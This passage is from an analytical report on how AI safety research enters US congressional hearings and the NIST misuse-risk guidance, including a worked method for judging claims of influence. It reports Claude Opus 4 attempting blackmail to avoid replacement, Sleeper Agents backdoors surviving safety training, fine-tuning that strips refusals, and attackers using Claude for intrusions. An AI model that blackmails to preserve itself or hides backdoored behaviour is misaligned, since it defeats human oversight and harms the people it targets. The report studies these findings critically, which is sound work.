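Other results look worse for Anthropic. On a set of tests about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, the updated R1 scored about 22 out of 100, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 80. If the scores are right, Claude had much more of the dangerous knowledge, and it answered about half of the 24 weapons questions despite its safeguards. Clark's argument that Claude is safer therefore depends on how often it refused, and 24 questions is a small sample for measuring that.

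Clark argues that tests like these should not be public because developers could then train their models to pass them. His reason is fair, but it leaves his testimony as the only source he offers for the results. A coder should list the results as original findings that a company reported about a competitor.

Clark cites *Sleeper Agents* as evidence that some risks are hard to test for, "which underscores a need for trust in AI model developers". The paper supports the claim about testing. But if a developer's own safety training can fail to remove hidden behaviour, that is at least as good a reason for outside scrutiny as for trusting the developer. Elsewhere in the statement, Clark does ask Congress to fund government testing.

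### When witnesses cite themselves

Five of the 13 safety works cited in July 2023 are by Anthropic, and three are by Russell and his colleagues. Bengio cites one of those three in his statement, *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper about whether an AI system would let people turn it off. A coder who looked only for witnesses citing their own work would miss this citation.

Committees invite researchers because they have done relevant work, so it is reasonable for witnesses to cite their own studies. Self-citation is more of a concern when the witness has a commercial interest or when nobody else can see the evidence. Russell's Go study is published and describes a weakness that others can test, while Anthropic's biology study was private and came from a company that sells one of the systems under discussion.

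Amodei told senators that strict tests could substantially slow AI development and that this might be necessary. That seems to go against his company's commercial interest, but a company with a large safety team could also benefit from rules that its competitors would find harder to meet. We can't tell from his written statement whether safety or commercial advantage mattered more to him.

Self-citation also occurs outside companies. Mahmood's April 2026 testimony is about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. He cites a report he co-wrote at his think tank, a letter from OpenAI and a paper by DeepSeek. The letter and the paper also come from interested parties, but readers can at least compare what OpenAI, the accuser, and DeepSeek, the accused, say.

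### From a spoken remark to its source

In his opening remarks to senators in July 2023, Russell said that social media algorithms trained to maximise clicks had "learned to do so by manipulating human users and polarizing societies". He did not name a study.

The passage on manipulation in Russell's written statement cites his own research. Footnote 18 refers to *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), which he wrote with Carroll, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan.

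The next step is to compare the evidence with the remark. In the written passage, Russell says "theoretical analysis and simulations suggest" that these systems manipulate users. He bases the claim about polarisation on common sense, reasoning that people with extreme views are more predictable. He also says researchers can't test such hypotheses in large-scale experiments because social media companies are too secretive.

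In the spoken version, Russell presented a result from simulations as a fact about real platforms and a plausible inference as part of the finding. The remark should be classified as overstated. It may still be true, but the cited study can't show that. Russell repeats the stronger version later in his written statement, so a coder who read only that passage would miss the qualification.

A detail that looks wrong sometimes comes from another version of the same research. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that at the June 2025 hearing Representative Neal Dunn asked about a test in which Claude "attempted to blackmail the chief engineer". In his written statement, Clark said the target was an executive.

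But Anthropic had published two versions of the experiment. In the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the model learns from company emails that it will soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. In one variant, it attempted to blackmail the engineer in 84 per cent of runs. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a follow-up that Anthropic published five days before the hearing, the target is an executive and the researchers tested 16 models from several companies. Dunn's "engineer" therefore matches the system card, and only "chief" looks like an addition, which is a minor change.

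Clark's description should be classified as accurate but incomplete. He says that the company was fictional, that the situation was extreme and that nobody had yet seen such behaviour in the real world. But he gives no rates and says only that Claude attempted blackmail "in some scenarios", which is a mild description of a rate of 84 per cent. The researchers had designed the scenario so that the model had little choice except blackmail or accepting its replacement, so the figure doesn't predict how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

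Clark then concludes that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China". The blackmail experiment doesn't support this comparison, because in the follow-up, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of runs and DeepSeek's R1 in 79 per cent. Clark could defend his claim with other evidence, such as DeepSeek's lack of a published safety policy.

According to the LessWrong post, Dunn also asked about "sleeper agents" that could act normally for months before activating. Hubinger and colleagues trained their models to respond to a signal in the prompt and did not observe a model waiting for months. The phrase about months is the post's paraphrase, so readers should check the official transcript before attributing the error to Dunn.

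Members can also change a witness's written claims when they restate them. In July 2023, Senator Blumenthal said that "a number of you" had put the worst biological dangers two years away. Only one of the three written statements, Amodei's, gives a timeframe for those dangers, which is two to three years.

### How the subjects changed

In July 2023, the witnesses spent much of their time on the misuse of biology, loss of control, and new rules. Bengio and Russell both called for licences for AI developers, and Amodei wanted to require new models to pass safety tests before release. Blumenthal listed licensing first among the rules he thought both parties might support.

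By June 2025, competition with China was the main subject at the House China committee, though loss of control was still on the agenda. The senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from *The Matrix* and announced a bill to require advanced AI to be aligned with human values. Beall asked Congress to set up a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control. Biology also still came up, but now as a comparison between Chinese and American models.

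The evidence on deception improved between the two hearings. In 2023, Russell wrote that future systems might deceive people about their intentions, and cited books and a paper that classified risks. Bengio linked to a news story about GPT-4 hiring an unwitting worker. By 2025, Clark could describe controlled experiments, and a Republican member raised one of them himself.

In November 2025, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked Anthropic to testify about an operation in which attackers had used Claude to break into computer systems. According to the company, Claude did about 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and people stepped in mainly for strategic decisions. The committee's footnoted letter relies on Anthropic's own report, so the company that made the tool was also a source of the evidence. Because the letter is a request for testimony, it should be counted with a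 hearing record only if a member entered it there.

The two hearings in 2026 continued this trend. The April hearing was about Chinese companies copying American models, and the June hearing was about how advanced models and coding tools affect cybersecurity.

Congress had already discussed actual harms as well as hypothetical dangers. Russell's 2023 statement includes lawyers fined for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and people whom the chatbot had falsely accused of crimes. The later incidents differed because they were deliberate attacks, and in one of them the AI system did most of the work.

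### Party control and the choice of witnesses

These six hearings can't show whether party control caused the change, because the date, the chamber and the committee's job changed along with the party. The first three hearings were before one Senate subcommittee with a Democratic chair. The last three were in the House under Republican chairs, two of them before a committee that exists to study competition with the Chinese Communist Party. A fairer test would follow one committee, such as Senate Judiciary or Senate Commerce, from 2023 into 2025, when control of the Senate passed from Democrats to Republicans.

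Members' statements are weak evidence against a simple party explanation. Hawley, a Republican, worked with Blumenthal, a Democrat, on AI bills in 2023. Dunn, another Republican, took the blackmail test seriously at a 2025 hearing, where Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, was as worried about China as the Republican chairman. But Democrats and Republicans could share the same fears and still want different laws.

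Anthropic testified at both counted hearings. In 2023, Amodei wanted Congress to require tests that models must pass before release. In 2025, Clark asked for more government testing capacity and faster adoption of AI by agencies, and stressed that Anthropic kept full control over when to release its models. Both times, the first request was to protect the American lead in chips. The company apparently adapted its requests to a Congress and an administration less interested in regulation, or to a committee focused on China.

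Committee majorities choose most witnesses, and the minority usually gets to invite at least one. The September 2025 House volume labels Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings as the "Minority Witness". A coder should note this label where it exists, because it shows which side invited the witness.

Russell points out that all three witnesses in July 2023 had signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They were unlikely to dispute the size of the danger, so their agreement is weak evidence of how divided the field was. Russell does mention one sceptical paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. One of its authors, Margaret Mitchell, testified to the same subcommittee 14 months later, but a search for her name would miss the connection because the paper lists her under the pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

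The panel for the September 2024 hearing, "Insiders' Perspectives", was chosen for its experience inside AI companies. Mitchell and Saunders had both worked at companies developing AI. Former employees can describe how a company makes decisions, which may never appear in a published study, so a low count of safety papers in their statements would be weak evidence that safety mattered less to them.

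Part of the change is also due to newer research. *Sleeper Agents* came out in January 2024 and the blackmail tests in 2025, so no witness could have cited them to the Senate in July 2023.

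## Judging whether a citation shows influence

Jack Clark described *Sleeper Agents* to a House committee in June 2025. The hearing record shows that the paper reached Congress, but neither the record nor a count of references can show whether it changed any member's mind. Researchers and funders often want to claim that kind of influence, and they need other evidence to support it.

### Four claims and the evidence for each

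Someone who says that a study "informed federal guidance" could mean any of these:

1. A federal document cites the study. The entry in the document is enough evidence, provided the claim names the version.
2. The study supports a particular passage. To check this, a reader has to find the passage, read the study and see whether it backs up what the writers say.
3. The writers would have written something different without the study. Evidence for this comes from earlier drafts, public comments, dates and the writers' own accounts, along with a search for anything else that could have led to the same words.
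4. People changed what they do as a result. This evidence has to come from outside the document, such as a developer's records showing that it changed a procedure because of the guidance.

The fine-tuning paper by Qi and colleagues easily meets the first two criteria. The U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) cites it in the January 2025 draft on misuse risk, and the paper's experiments support the draft's warning that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals.

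The third claim is doubtful, because other groups had found much the same danger. In their comments on AISI's first draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in Oxford, cite three other papers from 2023 on removing a model's safeguards. If AISI's staff had never seen the paper by Qi and colleagues, they could have cited one of those and kept the sentence. The fourth claim would need evidence that a developer restricted fine-tuning because AISI had advised it to consider doing so, and the draft contains no such evidence.

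### How process tracing works

Process tracing tests a causal story about a single case. Political scientists use it when they can't run an experiment. The investigator writes down the story and its main rivals, works out what traces each would leave, and then looks for those traces. The predictions need to come first, because almost any evidence can seem to fit a favourite story afterwards.

Some evidence can only rule out a claim of influence. For example, a comment can't have changed a draft if it arrived after the revision, but arriving earlier proves little because every comment submitted on time did too. Political scientists call this a hoop test. Other evidence, known as a smoking gun, can nearly prove influence. An email in which an official wrote "we added this because of GovAI's comment" would qualify, but its absence would show little because officials seldom write such emails.

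Most traces fall somewhere between these extremes, and Bayes' rule shows how much each should change a reader's mind:

P(mattered | trace) = P(mattered) × P(trace | mattered) / [P(mattered) × P(trace | mattered) + P(did not matter) × P(trace | did not matter)]

Here is an example with invented numbers. Before looking at the evidence, a reader thinks there is a 0.2 chance that a study changed a passage. The reader then finds that the passage uses the study's main idea. The chance of finding this would be 0.8 if the study had mattered and 0.4 if it hadn't, since the idea was also circulating elsewhere. The new probability is

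(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.16 / 0.48 = 1/3.

The evidence makes it more likely that the study changed the passage, but it probably still didn't. The result depends most on how often the trace would appear without the study's influence. If the passage had instead repeated an odd phrase from the study, and the chance of that happening without its influence was only 0.05, the probability of influence would have risen to 0.16 / 0.20, or 0.8.

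A second sign of influence strengthens the case only if it adds new information. When a passage uses a study's idea and also cites the study, the two signs are weaker evidence than two independent ones, because someone who takes an idea from a paper usually cites it.

Nobody knows the true probabilities in a real case, but writing down estimates is useful because it makes anyone claiming influence state how likely the same text would have been without it. People who believe in their own influence tend to forget to consider this.

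### Public comments on the misuse-risk drafts

The two drafts of NIST AI 800-1 suit this method because AISI asked for comments between them. NIST credits feedback from more than 70 experts for improving the second draft but doesn't say who asked for which changes, so a reader has to find a request, compare the two drafts, and check whether anyone else made the same request.

The first round of comments has the docket number NIST-2024-0002, as shown on the Mercatus Center's comment (2024). The second is NIST-2025-0001, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025). Quoting from the official docket is safer than quoting from a group's website, because the group may have edited its comment before posting it. For example, Hanke, Hopkins and colleagues say in *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) that they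 lightly edited theirs.

#### Requests that AISI had already met

Some requests can't be counted as influential because an earlier draft already included what they asked for. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked for a way to report incidents of misuse in its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and non-profits that promotes open AI, asked for programmes that reward people for finding flaws. Both measures are in the U.S. AI Safety Institute's January 2025 draft, but they were already in its July 2024 draft. Anyone who read only the later draft could wrongly conclude that the requests had influenced it.

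#### The AI Alliance and marginal risk

In a note introducing its comment, the AI Alliance says that NIST "adopted many of our recommendations". One of the Alliance's main requests was for AISI to judge models by their marginal risk, following a July 2024 report on open models by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of the Commerce Department.

In January, AISI added marginal risk to the draft's scope and cited the NTIA report beside it. This was a smaller change than it sounds, because AISI had already told developers in the July draft to compare a model with other tools available to an attacker.

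The request was also common. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the software industry association SIIA, suggested a marginal risk framework. TechFreedom (2024), a think tank, complained that AISI had failed to apply NTIA's analysis. AISI could also have followed NTIA without prompting, because both belong to the same department.

As a rough guess, the chance of seeing this change is 0.9 if the AI Alliance's comment mattered and 0.7 if it didn't. If we again start with a 0.2 probability that the comment mattered, seeing the change raises it only to 0.24.

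The evidence of influence is stronger for a smaller request from the AI Alliance. The Alliance asked AISI to recommend that developers of open models set up feedback mechanisms to learn about harmful outputs. The July draft had no such advice, but in January AISI added a recommendation to "maintain a feedback mechanism to learn of misuse incidents" when a model's weights are available. This wording is closer to the Alliance's request than to GovAI's nearest one, which was for two-way communication with companies that build on a model.

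The AI Alliance is right that AISI made many of the changes it wanted, but the public evidence doesn't show that AISI made most of them because of the Alliance's comment. The critics of the first draft have a stronger claim to influence as a group. SIIA, GovAI, TechFreedom and the Center for Data Innovation also wanted AISI to think harder about open models, and the Mercatus fellow called open-source AI an "inconvenient afterthought" in the July draft. AISI would probably have made the same changes if any one of these critics had stayed silent, but it might not have if all of them had.

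#### GovAI and physical security

Schuett and colleagues made a more distinctive request. They proposed adding a sentence about physical security to Practice 2.2, which is about planning, so that developers would think about locks and guards as well as software. AISI then added "physical security practices" to that practice. The request doesn't appear in the comments from the AI Alliance or the Center for Data Innovation, or in SIIA's summary of its own comments.

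AISI's staff could plausibly have got the idea from the same source as Schuett and colleagues, a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. AISI names that code in the January draft, in new advice on transparency reports. Its staff could also have got the idea from another commenter.

If the chance of this change was 0.8 with GovAI's influence and 0.2 without it, the probability that GovAI influenced the change rises from 0.2 to 0.5. This is one of the best-supported claims from the first round, but it concerns a few words in voluntary guidance. AISI's internal notes on how it handled each comment, if they exist, would be much better evidence than the match between GovAI's comment and the change.

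#### The Center for AI Policy and the lifecycle

The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) is more careful. The advocacy group says it is pleased to see changes "aligned with" its earlier feedback, without strictly claiming that its feedback caused them. As an example, it says the second draft has more detail on timelines across the AI lifecycle, and that NIST presents this as an iterative process.

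The wording about an iterative process is not evidence of influence, because AISI had used almost the same words in July. The lifecycle detail was new in January, when AISI added a diagram showing which objectives matter at each stage, from planning a model to monitoring it. But AISI credits the diagram to an OECD framework, and a diagram is an obvious improvement to a guide with seven objectives. To support a stronger claim of influence, a reader would need to see what the group asked for in its first comment and how specific the request was.

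| Request | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft | Evidence that one commenter caused a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounties for finding flaws | Yes | Yes | None |
| Reporting of misuse incidents | Yes | Yes | None |
| Iterative process | Yes | Yes | None |
| Marginal risk | In part | Yes | Weak |
| Lifecycle detail | In part | Yes | Weak |
| Feedback on open models | No | Yes | Moderate |
| Physical security | No | Yes | Moderate |
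| Safety cases | No | Not in the main text | None |

#### Matching words and matching ideas

A search for a commenter's words can also mislead. SIIA suggested that AISI label practices as "aspirational" where no technical guidance exists. AISI defined an objective as "an aspirational outcome" in July and changed this to "a target outcome" in January. It also added a footnote saying that developers may be unable to fully achieve some objectives given the current state of the science, which is close to what SIIA wanted. Someone who searched only for "aspirational" would miss the footnote and could conclude that AISI had rejected the idea.

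### What critics still found missing

The Center for AI Policy asked for five more changes in March 2025:

- Companies should decide what level of risk is unacceptable before they measure it.
- AISI should explain which records companies ought to share beyond their public reports.
- Companies should promise not to retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns in good faith.
- Incident reports should cover security incidents as well as confirmed misuse.
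- An appendix should give examples of ways to release a model, with different levels of access and openness.

The group accepted that the guidance was about misuse, but asked NIST for a companion document on technical risks such as misalignment and loss of control. Neither the misuse-risk drafts nor the final generative AI profile covers loss of control.

Some first-round requests failed even though more than one group made them. Schuett and colleagues wanted advice on monitoring AI agents, and the Center for Data Innovation wanted AISI to address networks of agents, where misuse can spread from one agent to the next. The main text of the January draft has no advice on either. AISI also left out GovAI's requests to report near misses and to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

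An honest claim of influence would mention these failures. GovAI can cite physical security as a success, but the five main recommendations in its summary included safety cases and agents, not physical security.

### Influence without a citation

Guidance can move closer to a study's argument even as it stops citing the study, as happened with AISI's guidance on risk thresholds. In January, AISI dropped its advice to set risk thresholds, along with its citation of a GovAI paper by Koessler and colleagues. In their comment, Schuett and colleagues had used that paper to argue that risk estimates are too unreliable for deciding whether to release a model. They preferred capability thresholds, under which a developer releases a model with a dangerous ability only if the model has adequate safeguards.

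AISI's new advice to match safeguards to a model's expected abilities is closer to what GovAI wanted, but someone counting references would still record a loss for GovAI.

This was at most a partial success for the paper. AISI didn't adopt capability thresholds, and it still tells developers to consider their own risk tolerance. Companies that disliked thresholds of any kind would also have welcomed the change. As Schuett and colleagues point out, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already using the approach GovAI recommended.

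Research can influence official guidance through company practice without being cited. Researchers may persuade companies to adopt a safeguard, and officials may then copy it from the companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks. AISI refers to those commitments in the January draft, but the reference doesn't show which research shaped them.

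Research also reaches agencies through people. GovAI belonged to AISI's research consortium, and Schuett was a member of one of its working groups. A suggestion he made there would not appear in an endnote. Staff and guest researchers draw on what they have read, and many of them move between governments, companies and research groups. Schuett had worked on Google DeepMind's policy team and advised the British government. An idea's origin is hard to identify when the same few people have discussed it in several places.

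Other ideas become so familiar that nobody cites them. In both drafts, AISI tells developers to avoid testing a model on data used to train it, without citing a source in the main text. In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), the sociologist Carol Weiss called this kind of influence "enlightenment". She argued that research mostly affects policy by gradually changing how officials think about a problem, and that they can rarely name the study responsible.

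Interviews and meeting records are the obvious evidence for these routes, but both have limits. Officials forget where they heard things, and researchers tend to remember mainly the meetings that went well. An interview is more convincing if the official mentions a study before the interviewer does.

### Citations without influence

Writers often add sources to text that already exists. In July 2024, AISI advised developers to collect reports of misuse in a commonly used format, and gave no source. In January 2025 it kept the advice in nearly the same wording and added a link to the OECD's incident monitor as an example. The link contains a search with an end date of 19 December 2024, so someone probably copied it around then, less than four weeks before the January release. The monitor can't have inspired the July advice unless AISI already knew of it and didn't cite it.

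References that aren't linked to a passage are even weaker evidence of influence, because no passage shows what the writers took from them. When a witness cites their own study in testimony, the citation shows only that they wanted Congress to hear about it.

Writers also look for sources to support decisions they have already made. In January, AISI cited the paper by Kapoor and colleagues on open models in a new place, beside the statement about marginal risk in the draft's scope. AISI may have added this citation to support a decision it had made for other reasons, rather than because the paper had become more influential. It already knew the paper in July, and commenters had since asked for more emphasis on marginal risk.

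Weiss also described the use of research to support a decision it didn't cause, and didn't consider this improper as long as people represent the findings fairly. A good source can make such a decision easier to defend. This is useful, but contributes less than changing the decision would.

### What citation counts are good for

Citation counts are useful because they draw on public documents, anyone can check them, and they allow comparisons across many documents. Interviews don't reliably offer these advantages, and an organisation describing its own influence will usually choose its best example.

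Citation counts can also reveal patterns that single cases don't show. In *Coevolution of policy and science during the pandemic* (2021), Yin and colleagues matched policy documents on COVID-19 with the research they cited. They found that the documents drew heavily on recent, peer-reviewed work, but that international bodies such as the World Health Organization made most of these citations. National governments used much of the science indirectly, by citing those bodies. CRS analysts do something similar when they cite NIST guidance instead of the studies behind it.

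The argument against citation counts is that they miss much of the influence research has on policy. In *Policy documents as sources for measuring societal impact* (2016), Bornmann, Haunschild and Marx found that only 1.2 per cent of more than 190,000 papers on climate change were mentioned in a large database of policy documents. Climate policy plainly depends on climate science, so the low count can't mean that the other 98.8 per cent contributed nothing. Some of that research reaches officials through summaries and later papers, and some relevant documents weren't in the database.

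Citation counts also give every reference the same weight, whether the paper gave AISI a test method or someone added it in the last week of drafting. If funders reward the total, researchers will have a reason to seek easy mentions, perhaps by sending their papers to every agency that asks for comments.

Citation counts work best as a starting point. They can show which kinds of research appear in which documents and where to look for influence. A funder deciding whether a grant changed federal guidance should trace a few of the most promising citations in detail. It should also trace one or two uncited projects to check for influence that the count misses.

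### A checklist for someone else's claim

1. Which of the four claims is the person making? "Informed" and "shaped" often mean only that a document cites the work.
2. Which version of the document do they mean, and does the passage say what they claim?
3. Was the idea already in an earlier draft?
4. Who else asked for the same thing, and could the writers have found it in a law, an international agreement or company practice?
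5. How likely is it that the writers would have produced the same text anyway?
6. What did the person ask for and not get?
7. Does anyone without a stake in the answer support the claim?
8. If the claim is about practice, who did something differently, and what shows that the document was the reason?
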